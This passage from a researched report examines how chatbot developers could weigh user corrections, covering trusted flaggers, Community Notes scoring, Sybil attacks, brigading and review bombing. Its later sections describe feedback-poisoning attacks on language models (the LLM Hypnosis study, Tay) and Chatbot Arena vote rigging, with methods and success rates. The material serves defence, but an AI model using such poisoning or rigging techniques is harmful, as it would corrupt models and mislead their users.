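European law applies a similar idea to organisations. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), online platforms must prioritise notices of illegal content from *trusted flaggers* within their area of expertise. National regulators grant this status. *Understanding the Emerging Role of Trusted Flaggers* (2026) explains that applicants must show competence, independence from platforms, and care and accuracy in their notices. Trusted flaggers must also publish annual reports, and regulators can suspend or revoke the status if a flagger's notices are inaccurate or poorly supported.

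The Act also requires platforms to stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones, but only for a reasonable period, after a warning, and after considering each case individually.

These rules cover illegal content, but a developer could adopt a similar arrangement for an AI model's factual mistakes. A medicines regulator might get priority for corrections about drugs, and Kestria's parliamentary library for corrections about office-holders. The developer would check their reports sooner but could still reject them. Unlike most chatbot users, organisations also have public track records and many chances to build them.

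Platforms used to choose trusted flaggers privately and voluntarily. The Digital Services Act made the status official and opened it to government bodies, which raised concerns about freedom of expression. van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Article 22 Digital Services Act*, examines these concerns and recommends stronger safeguards for users. A government body whose corrections get priority could press a developer to change accurate answers that embarrass it, so its corrections need checking like anyone else's.

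### Objections to scoring users

Weighting users by how often they agree with the majority can give too little weight to people who know something most others don't. If only speakers of a minority language in Kestria notice the assistant's mistakes about their region, disagreeing with everyone else will lower their scores, and the developer will discount the corrections it needs. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that their ability estimates could be biased against people with valid minority views. Scoring users only against answers the developer has checked reduces this risk, as long as it checks some of the minority's corrections. Romaniega Sancho suggests a minimum weight so that nobody loses their vote. The developer could also look for agreement between groups that usually disagree, which the next section discusses.

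Scoring also requires the developer to track users by linking their corrections across conversations, which the privacy methods described earlier try to avoid. The developer could delete the messages and, for each account and subject, keep only the number of corrections checked and the number that were right. Even those numbers can be revealing if the subject is HIV medication. Users should at least be able to see and challenge their scores. On these grounds, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* defends a single visible weight per person as easier to audit, while conceding that it is less accurate than Dawid–Skene.

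Finally, people can earn a high weight in order to misuse it. An account that makes 50 easy, correct corrections, such as to yesterday's sports results, raises its likelihood ratio from 4 to 54 under the scheme above. If three such accounts then falsely claim that Rask is prime minister, they raise a 5% prior probability of error to 99.99%, whereas three ordinary users would raise it to 77%. Capping each account's likelihood ratio at 10 would lower the result only to 98%, so the developer also needs the defences against fake accounts covered in a later section. The false claims lead to only one unnecessary look-up if the developer uses the weights just to decide which answers to check first, but they will make the assistant name the wrong prime minister if the developer lets the weights change the model automatically.

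## Requiring agreement among people who usually disagree

A user with a good record can still be biased. All 240 users who named Teo Rask might be his supporters, and their correction would be more convincing if Marta Oblin's supporters accepted it too. *Bridging* means ranking a claim by its support among people who usually disagree. X, formerly Twitter, uses it in Community Notes, where volunteers write and rate short notes that correct misleading posts. Meta, TikTok and Google have since introduced similar systems.

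Peng and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Rescuing Counterspeech*, explain why requiring agreement between groups that usually disagree might work. Suppose one group tends to believe a false claim and another tends to doubt it. A correction that only the doubters like won't persuade the believers, and one that only the believers like probably doesn't correct anything. A correction that both groups like is likely to be accurate and persuasive. This argument assumes that at least one group can recognise the mistake. People of every political view got vos Savant's puzzle wrong, so agreement between left and right would have been no evidence against her.

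### How Community Notes scores a note

According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), contributors must have been active on X for at least six months, with a verified phone number and no record of breaking the rules. They rate each other's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The scoring method comes from *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper named after the project's original title. Its core is an equation that predicts each rating:

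predicted rating = average + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

- The **average** is the general level of all ratings.
- The **rater intercept** measures how generous a person's ratings usually are.
- The **rater factor** measures a person's viewpoint. People who rate the same notes alike get similar factors. The algorithm has no information about anyone's politics, but the factor turns out to match the left–right divide closely.
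- The **note factor** measures which viewpoint the note appeals to. Multiplying the two factors gives a positive number if the note and the rater are on the same side and a negative one if they are on opposite sides.
- The **note intercept** measures the support that the other terms can't explain. X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

The algorithm chooses all these numbers together by making this total as small as possible:

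squared prediction errors + 0.15 × squared intercepts + 0.03 × squared factors

The penalties on large numbers, called *regularisation*, stop the algorithm from drawing strong conclusions from a few ratings. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, the algorithm attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that, with X's current scaling, the intercept penalty has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings to every note, each equal to what the rater would give a note with an intercept of zero.

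X's core algorithm shows a note only if its intercept is at least 0.40, its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several other checks. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives typical values of 0.17 for the average and 0.17 for the rater intercept. With those values, a typical rater with a neutral viewpoint would give a note at the 0.40 threshold a rating of 0.17 + 0.17 + 0.40 = 0.74, about halfway between "somewhat helpful" and "helpful".

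A note also needs a minimum number of ratings to reach the threshold, because the nine imaginary ratings hold its intercept down. A note that appeals equally to all viewpoints needs about 14 ratings if everybody finds it helpful, 23 if 90% do, and 60 if 80% do.

### Forty ratings from one camp

Suppose a post on X says that Rask is prime minister of Kestria, and a contributor proposes a note saying that Oblin still holds the office. Give Oblin's supporters a factor of +0.5 and Rask's supporters −0.5, and assume they are all typically generous. Fitting only the note's intercept and factor gives these results for forty ratings:

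| Oblin's supporters who found it helpful | Rask's supporters who found it helpful | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 40 | nobody rated it | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 36 of 36 | 0 of 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0.46 | 0 |

Only the note with support from both camps passes, although another note received only favorable ratings. When all forty ratings come from Oblin's supporters, the algorithm can attribute them either to the note's quality or to its appeal to her side. The second explanation incurs a smaller penalty, so the algorithm attributes most of the support to the viewpoint factor. Even a million more ratings from the same camp wouldn't raise the intercept above 0.30. When both camps like the note, viewpoint can't explain their agreement, so the intercept has to rise.

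### The effect of notes, and how few appear

Studies that Laprevotte cites found that notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45–62%. In another, medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, when most of its eventual viewers have usually already seen it. This delay may be why a study of the programme's gradual introduction found only a limited effect on overall engagement with misinformation.

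Most notes never appear. In the January 2025 data that Selvam and colleagues analysed, contributors had proposed 1.85 million notes. X was showing 7.9% of them, had rated 4.0% unhelpful, and was waiting for more ratings on the other 88.1%.

Many of these notes seem to have enough support but too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 waiting notes that met all the core algorithm's other requirements. About a third would pass if they kept getting ratings like the ones they already had. But waiting rarely helps. Of the older notes in this group, 69% received no more ratings from qualified contributors after the third day.

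Laprevotte proposes that X also publish a note if it has stronger support, on eight measures, than at least five notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule added 35,945 to those X had shown. Randomly chosen raters liked the additions about as much as the notes that only X's system had published (86% helpful in both cases). The combined system would make it easier for five established accounts to get notes published, raising their success rate from 4.0% to 17.7% of targeted notes. But it would make it harder for a single account to suppress notes, lowering its success rate from 24.4% to 5.6% of its targets.

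Small language communities have particular trouble getting enough ratings. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found that X had published 7.8% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The typical Greek note had 19 ratings and the typical note overall had 37. When they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%. Even a good correction about a small country like Kestria could fail because too few people rated it.

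### A second dimension of disagreement

X's algorithm gives each person one viewpoint factor, so it can represent only one kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted it with two factors, using 212.9 million ratings. In a related test on ratings left out of the fit, adding the second factor reduced prediction error by 6.0%, while adding a third reduced it by only another 0.3%. The first factor roughly matched left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news organisations, because notes about COVID and Ukraine had the most extreme positions on it. They did not measure trust directly, so this label is tentative.

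Two people can therefore vote the same way and still disagree about whether to believe a health agency. Some notes with at least 100 ratings barely divided raters on the left from those on the right. Of these notes, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second factor, but 11.7% of those that divided them most.

Adding a second factor to the algorithm wouldn't be enough to get the missing notes published. The notes' intercepts were low in both versions, and some of the notes may be less helpful. X would have to decide which disagreements a note needs to bridge. Requiring agreement across both disagreements would be stricter than the present rule, and accepting agreement across either would be more lenient.

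### Manufactured agreement

The algorithm infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, so one group can run accounts that appear to hold opposing views. When those accounts agree on a note, it looks like bridging. Selvam and colleagues estimated that, among notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% over the threshold.

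The simulation covered only the core algorithm, so the 10.7% is not an estimate of how often such an attack would succeed on X. X's full system also looks for accounts that act together, and a bad note that does appear attracts new ratings that may remove it. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, and X deployed a new defence as part of the project. It now calculates a separate score from ratings that it has asked contributors to give, and holds a note back if this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings. Volunteered ratings can't affect the separate score, so an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts if X asked a random 1% of contributors.

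People can also suppress a note openly. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a conspiracy channel's false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The channel then asked its subscribers on the messaging app Telegram, who numbered more than 160,000, to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost that status. The journalists found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another.

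### Why chatbot corrections don't fit the algorithm

Community Notes works because many people rate the same short text. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, so the 10,000 people who asked about Kestria may have read thousands of different wordings. Even public chatbot answers have small audiences. Users can ask X's chatbot, Grok, about a post in the replies, and *Asking Grok* (2026) found that a typical Grok reply got only 44 views. A developer could use the standard records described earlier to pool different wordings, but those records contain only objections, and users who didn't object can't be counted as having rated the answer.

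Most users also lack the rating history needed to estimate their viewpoint. Andreou and Sirivianos excluded contributors with fewer than ten ratings, and regularisation still pulled the less active remaining contributors towards a neutral factor of zero. If the developer applied the algorithm to users who had each made only one correction, nearly everyone would look neutral. The factor term would then disappear, leaving an ordinary average with no bridging. The developer could try to guess users' politics from their other conversations, but that would mean profiling them on a highly sensitive subject.

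A system that copied Community Notes would also be bad at confirming right answers. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Contributors had written 2,981 notes saying that some of these posts were accurate, but X's scoring code never displays such notes. A developer needs to recognise when a disputed answer is right, because many will be.

### When agreement across camps helps

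For many disputes, bridging is unnecessary or harmful. The developer can check an official record to find out who governs Kestria and ask a pharmacist about a drug interaction. Waiting for opposing camps to agree as well would delay repairs that the developer already knew were right. It would also leave more errors unrepaired on some subjects than on others. Andreou and Sirivianos report that X had published 27.2% of notes about scams, but only 9.0% of those about COVID and vaccines and 6.7% of those about immigration. These differences don't show which notes were true. But if corrections follow the same pattern, a developer that repaired only the errors both camps recognised would fix a larger share of its mistakes about scams than of those about vaccines.

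When political motives might explain corrections, bridging is more useful for deciding which ones to investigate. Suppose that if Rask has become prime minister, 3% of users in each camp correct the assistant, and if he hasn't, 2% of his supporters but only 0.1% of Oblin's claim that he has. A correction from a Rask supporter then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and one from an Oblin supporter has a ratio of 30. The Oblin supporter's correction is much better evidence because Oblin's supporters would rather Rask weren't prime minister.

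Requiring agreement can also help with disputes about how to word an answer. An official record can show that Oblin is prime minister, but not how much the assistant should say about the allegation that her party rigged the count. Several answers may be accurate, and one that both camps consider fair has an advantage over the others.

### Trials with AI-written text

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested whether people with different politics would accept corrections written by AI. Over three months, their system published 1,614 notes on X, which they compared with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. X labelled the AI notes as AI-written, and 42,521 contributors rated notes in the study. On average, contributors on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes higher than the human ones. The advantage was about ten percentage points in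 the centre and smaller towards both extremes, especially on the right.

X nevertheless displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes. The AI system could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and had fewer ratings. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18). Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI contributors wrote half of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

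These notes corrected posts by people. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had opposing camps judge chatbot answers. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on controversial issues, such as abortion and gun control, and then showed them AI responses to questions based on real Reddit posts. Each person rated four responses. The table shows average approval of GPT-5.4's answers across 20 issues, on a scale from 0 to 1:

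| Type of answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Written from the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written from the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Each side's approval of the balanced answer was less than a tenth lower than its approval of an answer written from its own perspective, so people can approve of the same answer while disagreeing about the issue. However, the researchers chose questions of policy, such as whether to tax carbon, over questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They suspect that requiring approval from both sides would also encourage factual accuracy, but they leave factual disputes for later work.

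Neither study asked people who usually disagree to judge corrections to a chatbot's factual answers, and no published trial seems to have done so. It is therefore unknown how often such a process would choose the right correction.

### A panel of invited reviewers

A developer could avoid most of the problems with rating histories by inviting reviewers and asking them directly where they stand. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, did this with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. One of their methods, *max-min agreement*, ranks each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group:

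score = the smallest of the groups' approval rates

The score gives each group equal influence, whatever its size. The process also used the Community Notes algorithm and language models, and it produced joint statements that at least 84% of participants on each side supported.

For chatbot corrections, the process might work like this:

1. The developer picks a dispute that matters and that a reference source can't settle.
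2. An AI model drafts several possible answers with links to evidence. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) recommends a similar division of work, in which AI may write notes but only people rate them.
3. The developer recruits people from each camp and assigns them to disputes at random.
4. Reviewers rate the drafts and the assistant's original answer, all in fixed wording. They rate accuracy separately from fairness, so that a disagreeable fact doesn't count as an error.
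5. The developer ranks the drafts by their lowest approval in any camp, then checks the winner against the evidence before using it.

Suppose nine in ten reviewers support Oblin, and they consider three ways to describe her election:

| Proposed wording | Oblin's supporters | Rask's supporters | All reviewers | Max-min score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oblin won a fair election." | 95% | 10% | 87% | 10% |
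| "Oblin stole the election." | 5% | 90% | 14% | 5% |
| "The electoral commission declared Oblin the winner. Rask's party disputes the count." | 85% | 75% | 84% | 75% |

The first wording would win under a simple majority, while the third wins under max-min agreement. Whether that is an improvement depends on the facts. If independent observers checked the count and found no fraud, the third wording leaves out that important finding, perhaps because Rask's supporters would have rejected it. Some participants in the study by Stray and colleagues complained that balanced answers presented two sides where they believed there was only one. Before reviewers compare the wordings, the developer should therefore decide which established facts every draft must include.

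Random assignment also matters when every reviewer is honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) showed that someone who knows reviewers' past judgments can steer what a model learns by choosing which reviewers evaluate which items, without changing anyone's workload or the number of judgments each item receives.

The panel also needs enough reviewers in each camp. With 50 reviewers in a camp, a 75% approval rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Adding camps makes the lowest score less reliable, because it becomes more likely that at least one camp will score low by chance. If the true approval rate were 75% in each of ten camps of 50 reviewers, the lowest result would typically be about 66%. The developer might therefore limit itself to the two or three divisions that matter most to the dispute. For vaccines, one of these should probably be trust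 in health agencies, since a panel balanced only between left and right could miss that division.

Volunteers may not provide enough reviews. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a working paper which found that after Grok became available, people wrote and rated fewer Community Notes than expected from earlier trends. Paying reviewers would help, but at 100 reviews per dispute, a thousand disputes a week would require 100,000 reviews. A developer would have to reserve review panels for the few disputes in which many people see the model's answer, the groups that usually disagree are known, and looking up the facts isn't enough to settle the question.

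## How organised campaigns imitate independent disagreement

A developer knows who its invited reviewers are, but it knows much less about the 240 accounts that named Teo Rask. Organised action by many accounts to change a rating, a ranking or an answer is called *brigading*, though very few accounts can be enough. In the earlier example, 20 objections among 1,000 exposures left a 0.5% probability that the answer was wrong. If one person then opened six accounts, asked the same question from each and objected every time, the formula would count the six as independent users and raise the probability to 95%.

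### Four sources of the same 240 messages

| Source | Kestrian example | False impression it gives |
|---|---|---|
| One operator with many accounts | A Rask campaign worker runs all 240 accounts | That 240 people object |
| Recruited people | A consultant pays 240 Kestrians to send the correction | Usually, that nobody asked them to |
| Open organisation | Rask's party asks its members, on its public website, to correct the assistant | None |
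| Separate reactions to one event | 240 people watch the same news bulletin and later use the assistant | None |

*Sybil accounts* are always deceptive, because one person or group runs them and makes them look like separate people. Recruitment is deceptive when it hides who is paying or asking. Party members who respond to a public appeal mean what they write, and anyone can read the appeal. People who send the same correction after watching the same news bulletin haven't coordinated at all.

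None of the four cases supplies 240 independent judgments. The campaign worker supplies one. The recruits supply more than one only if some of them considered whether the correction was true. If 30 of the party members had already noticed the assistant's answer and would have objected without the appeal, their objections are ordinary evidence, but the other 210 mostly show that the appeal reached its audience. The viewers all relied on one bulletin, so their messages add little to it unless they checked its claim themselves.

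A campaign can also be right. If Rask really has taken office, his party has a good reason to organise, and even the worker with 240 accounts is telling the truth about who governs Kestria. Discovering a campaign removes most of the evidence that the assistant's answer was wrong, but it doesn't show that the answer was correct, so the developer is nearly as uncertain as it was before the corrections arrived.

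### Douceur's result

The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, about networks of computers that share storage or work. These networks give the same job to several participants as a safeguard, which is useless if the participants are all one machine. Douceur proved that without a trusted authority to certify identities, one participant can always pose as several, except under conditions he considered unrealistic.

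A network without an authority can test newcomers directly by giving each one a task that uses up a limited resource, such as a computing puzzle. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten participants. If the tests don't all happen at once, the attacker can take them one after another and pass as any number of participants.

The alternative is to accept newcomers whom existing participants recommend. If three recommendations are enough, three dishonest participants can admit an unlimited number of fake ones. Even a single weak attacker can gain several identities if the participants who recommend newcomers test them at different times.

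To limit the attack, a network would need to meet three conditions:

- All participants have nearly the same resources.
- The whole system tests all identities at the same time.
- Any newcomer who isn't tested directly needs more recommendations than there are dishonest participants in the system.

An AI developer is better off than these networks because it controls the accounts and can act as the authority. But it usually knows only that somebody had an email address or passed a test meant to exclude bots, and one person can pass many such tests. If opening an account took ten minutes, one person could open 240 in a forty-hour week. Asking for a phone number makes the developer depend on how phone companies hand out numbers. Douceur warned about this kind of dependence, noting that a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would weaken a storage network that used those addresses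 to tell machines apart.

Even perfect identity checks would establish only that 240 different people sent the corrections. They wouldn't reveal that a consultant had paid them.

### Campaigns without form letters

When thousands of people send the same letter, the recipient can easily see that somebody organised them. AI can now write a different letter for each person to send.

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air-quality regulator voted 7 to 5 against fees meant to discourage gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees, when an agenda item normally draws fewer than six. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing custom letters. The regulator's staff asked a small sample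 of the senders to confirm their messages. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the emails.

Five replies are far too few to estimate how many emails were unauthorised, and the regulator drew no firm conclusion from them. CiviClick denies sending emails without consent or using AI to fabricate them, and the investigation couldn't establish how the campaign had used AI. The board also faced other pressure, including a federal prosecutor's threat of a legal challenge. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that lawmakers have asked for an inquiry, and that a business group in the San Francisco Bay Area used a similar AI-assisted service to email the local air regulator.

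Real people can also send a campaign's opinion in what look like their own words. In July 2026 a nonprofit called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted residents of Knoxville, Tennessee, asking them to support licence-plate cameras made by Flock, the company it was working with. One resident said the nonprofit offered to draft an email for her with AI, but supplied text only if she said she supported the cameras (Sledge, 2026, *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI*).

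The same group ran a campaign to get California's attorney general to settle his lawsuit against a film-studio merger. In *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, Antell (2026) describes entering a 14-word message on the group's website thanking the attorney general for trying to block the deal. The site's AI rewrote it to support the other side. If a sender hadn't read the draft closely, a regulator who phoned them would find a real person who remembered writing in.

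Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect AI agents to take over more of this work. They describe groups of agents that keep lasting identities and pursue a common goal while varying their tone and content. Methods for detecting coordinated accounts usually look for behaviour too similar to be independent, so agents with different vocabularies and posting times could evade them. The agents could also fake agreement between political camps, as in the simulated attacks on Community Notes. Much of this is a forecast, and reaching people doesn't guarantee influencing them. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on a Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, which detected no effect on opinions or turnout and found that 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content.

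Varied wording is now much weaker evidence that people wrote independently than it used to be. Repeated wording is still a useful sign of a campaign, since some campaigns will be careless. But a developer can't see the repetition if it keeps only the standard records described earlier, because the record reads "Teo Rask instead of Marta Oblin" whether 240 people wrote their own corrections or pasted the same one.

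### Review bombing

A *review bomb* is a sudden flood of negative reviews intended to damage a product's rating. The best-studied case is the video game *The Last of Us Part II*, released in June 2020. Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo (2021), in *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, collected 65,466 user reviews posted on the website Metacritic in the first six weeks. The average user score settled at about 5.7 out of 10, where 7 is typical.

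The researchers concluded that most of the reviewers were probably real people, although 79% of the 51,120 reviews in English came from accounts that had never reviewed anything else, which is also what a Sybil attack would look like. Only 1,722 reviews (3.4%) showed signs of fakery such as near-identical usernames or copied text, though these tests would miss skilful fakes. Some reviewers were angry about the game's female leads and gay characters, and others gave it high scores to offset the first group's ratings. About 80% of the accounts on each side had reviewed nothing else, so a rule that ignored new accounts would have removed most of both groups.

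Many reviewers in the second group were responding to the first group and said little about the game. The same could happen with corrections. If Rask's supporters publicised their campaign, Oblin's supporters might start praising the assistant for naming her, and the developer would be counting two groups' opinions of each other.

Players of *Helldivers 2* organised openly in May 2024, after Sony announced that PC players would need a PlayStation account. PC Gamer's *Steam review bombing is gaming's most powerful method of protest* reports 200,000 negative reviews on the games store Steam in under 48 hours, and Game World Observer (2024) counts more than 330,000 in three days. American players joined in although they could easily open an account. When Sony gave way, moderators on the game's Reddit page asked everyone to reverse their reviews, and Video Games Chronicle's *Helldivers 2 Steam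 reviews see a huge positive turn* reports that reviews became much more positive. The protest was sincere and had a real cause, but the review count was a poor measure of how many people the change would have affected.

Most surges have more ordinary explanations. Valve searched the entire history of its Steam store for unusual review activity and said that only a small number of the cases were review bombs unrelated to the game itself, in a 2019 statement quoted in Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*. It acted against 44 of them that year, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year* (2020). An AI developer that treated every jump in objections as an attack would probably be wrong most of the time.

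### Systems that learn from their users

*Feedback poisoning* means giving false feedback to a system that learns from it, to change how the system behaves. Spam filters were an early target. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless.

Gmail's filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of Google's defences against abuse, reports that advanced spammer groups regularly mark huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Whether or not they succeeded, these attempts show that attackers will put sustained effort into false feedback when they expect to profit from it.

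The best-known case involving a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft launched on Twitter and other services in March 2016. CNN (2016) reports that Tay was supposed to learn from conversations and was praising Hitler in less than a day. Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack. Users had found a command that made Tay repeat whatever they typed, so at least some of the offensive posts involved no learning. Since today's assistants don't learn during a conversation, a modern campaign would have to influence the data used for later training.

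### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

The website Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor asks a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Hiding the names is supposed to stop people voting for a favourite, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple word counts could identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy.

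The researchers then simulated an attacker who voted only when the chosen model appeared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fifth with 47,703 votes. Moving it up one place took 322 rigged votes, and moving it to first took 3,127. Because the model appeared rarely, the attacker would have had to ask about 18,000 questions to move it up one place and about 206,000 to move it to first.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a method that needs fewer votes. Chatbot Arena calculates all the models' scores together, so a vote between two other models can change the position of the model an attacker wants to promote. In simulations based on 1.7 million real votes, an attacker who voted in every comparison could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. In one demonstration, rigging raised a model 15 places, while about 27,000 new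 votes without rigging raised it by one.

Neither group attacked the real site. When the first study appeared, the site's operators knew of no such attack and were already strengthening its defences. The results also apply more directly to matters of taste than to facts, which a developer can often look up.

### LLM Hypnosis

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) tested whether an ordinary user could teach a model something false. The attacker could choose what to ask and rate the answers up or down, but couldn't write the answers or touch the training data. Most experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers checked the results on another model of about the same size.

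In the main test, they trained the model on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them poisoned to promote false claims about made-up things, such as an African animal called a wag. They then asked it to choose between a true and a false statement:

| Attacker's access | How often the model chose the false statement |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5% |
| Questions and ratings only | 51% or 65%, depending on the type of question |
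| Direct access to the training data | 97% |

The model's score on a short general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9% with direct access and stayed around 60% with ratings alone. A developer that checked only general ability after training would have missed the attack.

Adding honest feedback gave little protection. In an experiment with fake financial news, the original model chose the false headline 34% of the time. After training on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, it chose the false headline 73% of the time. The researchers suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and doesn't counteract them.

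A model that picked at random between two statements would choose the false one half the time, so 51% means that the attack made the model unsure about wags but did not convince it that they exist. The attack had less effect when the model had to answer in its own words. On open questions about the made-up subjects or the fake news, it kept giving its original answers even when 40% of a training set of up to 5,000 examples was poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, false claims appeared in 16% of answers. The attack worked better on programming, where a model trained on the usual 10% of poisoned feedback wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its open-ended solutions, perhaps because it already knew how to write the code with and without the flaw. With a different training method, the reported success rates for false claims were only 11% on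 two-option questions and 5% on open ones.

Hillel and colleagues trained only small open models and passed every poisoned rating straight into training, so their results don't show that a few hundred ratings could change ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Commercial developers may filter ratings, limit how many each account contributes, or test models for false beliefs before release. They also have far more feedback. The attack still worked when the poisoned ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary examples, but nobody has shown that it would work with millions.

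The experiment reveals a gap in the methods described so far, which look for objections. This attacker could succeed by praising false answers, which doesn't affect the pushback rate.

### Who would want to change an answer

Companies have the most obvious motive. Min and colleagues note that a high ranking on Chatbot Arena is valuable advertising, and Bursztein shows a black-market post about using Google's systems against a competitor. A drug company might also want an assistant to stop mentioning a side effect.

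Governments and political movements may find it easier to plant sources than to argue with a chatbot. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The copies seem to be intended for the programs that collect training data for AI models. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that sites of unknown origin targeted important US House races before the November 2026 elections. It also reports that ChatGPT drew on these sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

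Planted sources can also produce sincere corrections. If a fake Kestrian newspaper announces that Rask has taken office, honest readers may correct an assistant that still names Oblin. Their accounts are real and nobody recruited them, so looking for fake users wouldn't reveal the deception.

Some people run a campaign only to see whether they can. Bursztein reports that users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017. Pranksters are hard to predict because they may target an answer that matters to no one.

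A developer can still use motive to estimate how likely a campaign is. Campaigns limit the strength of the evidence in the same way shared misconceptions do. If one in ten right answers about disputed elections attracts a campaign this large, matching corrections can't raise a 5% prior probability that the model is wrong above 34%. For the melting point of tin, the figure might be one in 100,000, and the possibility of a campaign would hardly limit the evidence.

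Motive is a less reliable guide to who is responsible. Bursztein describes attackers who gave fake support to legitimate content, either to hide their own activity or to get innocent people punished. If Rask has become prime minister, Oblin's supporters could flood the assistant with obviously fake corrections naming Rask, hoping that the developer would throw out the genuine ones too.

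## Detecting faked corrections and limiting their effect

Each defence against an organised campaign stops some fake corrections but also shuts out some honest users:

| Defence | What it measures | What it stops | Honest users it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum account age | Time since the account opened | Accounts opened for the campaign | People who have just joined |
| Account cost | A payment or a verified phone number | Very large numbers of accounts | People without money or a phone of their own |
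| Rate limits | Corrections per account | One account sending hundreds | Specialists who find many errors |
| Coordination detectors | Similar wording, links or timing | Careless campaigns | Groups that share a source |
| Trust graphs | Links to people already trusted | Clusters of fake accounts | People with few connections |
| Proof of personhood | Whether each account belongs to a different human | One person posing as many | People without documents, or afraid to show them |

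### The price of a fake account

A minimum account age stops a campaign that starts this week, but a patient organiser can open accounts months early.

Phone verification makes fake accounts more expensive, but usually only slightly. Sellers run banks of SIM cards that receive the verification codes for fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices per verification of $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the US and $0.10 in the UK. At those prices, verifying 240 accounts would cost about $1,183 in Japan and $62 in the US. OpenAI has dropped phone verification for new ChatGPT accounts, according to its page *What does phone verification look like?*, but still requires it for a first API key, which lets software use the models. One number can verify up to three accounts, according to OpenAI's *How many times can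 I use the same phone number*.

Sharing a number makes fake accounts cheaper than they appear. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, give this formula for the cost of *g* accounts:

cost = K × ⌈g / m⌉ + c × g

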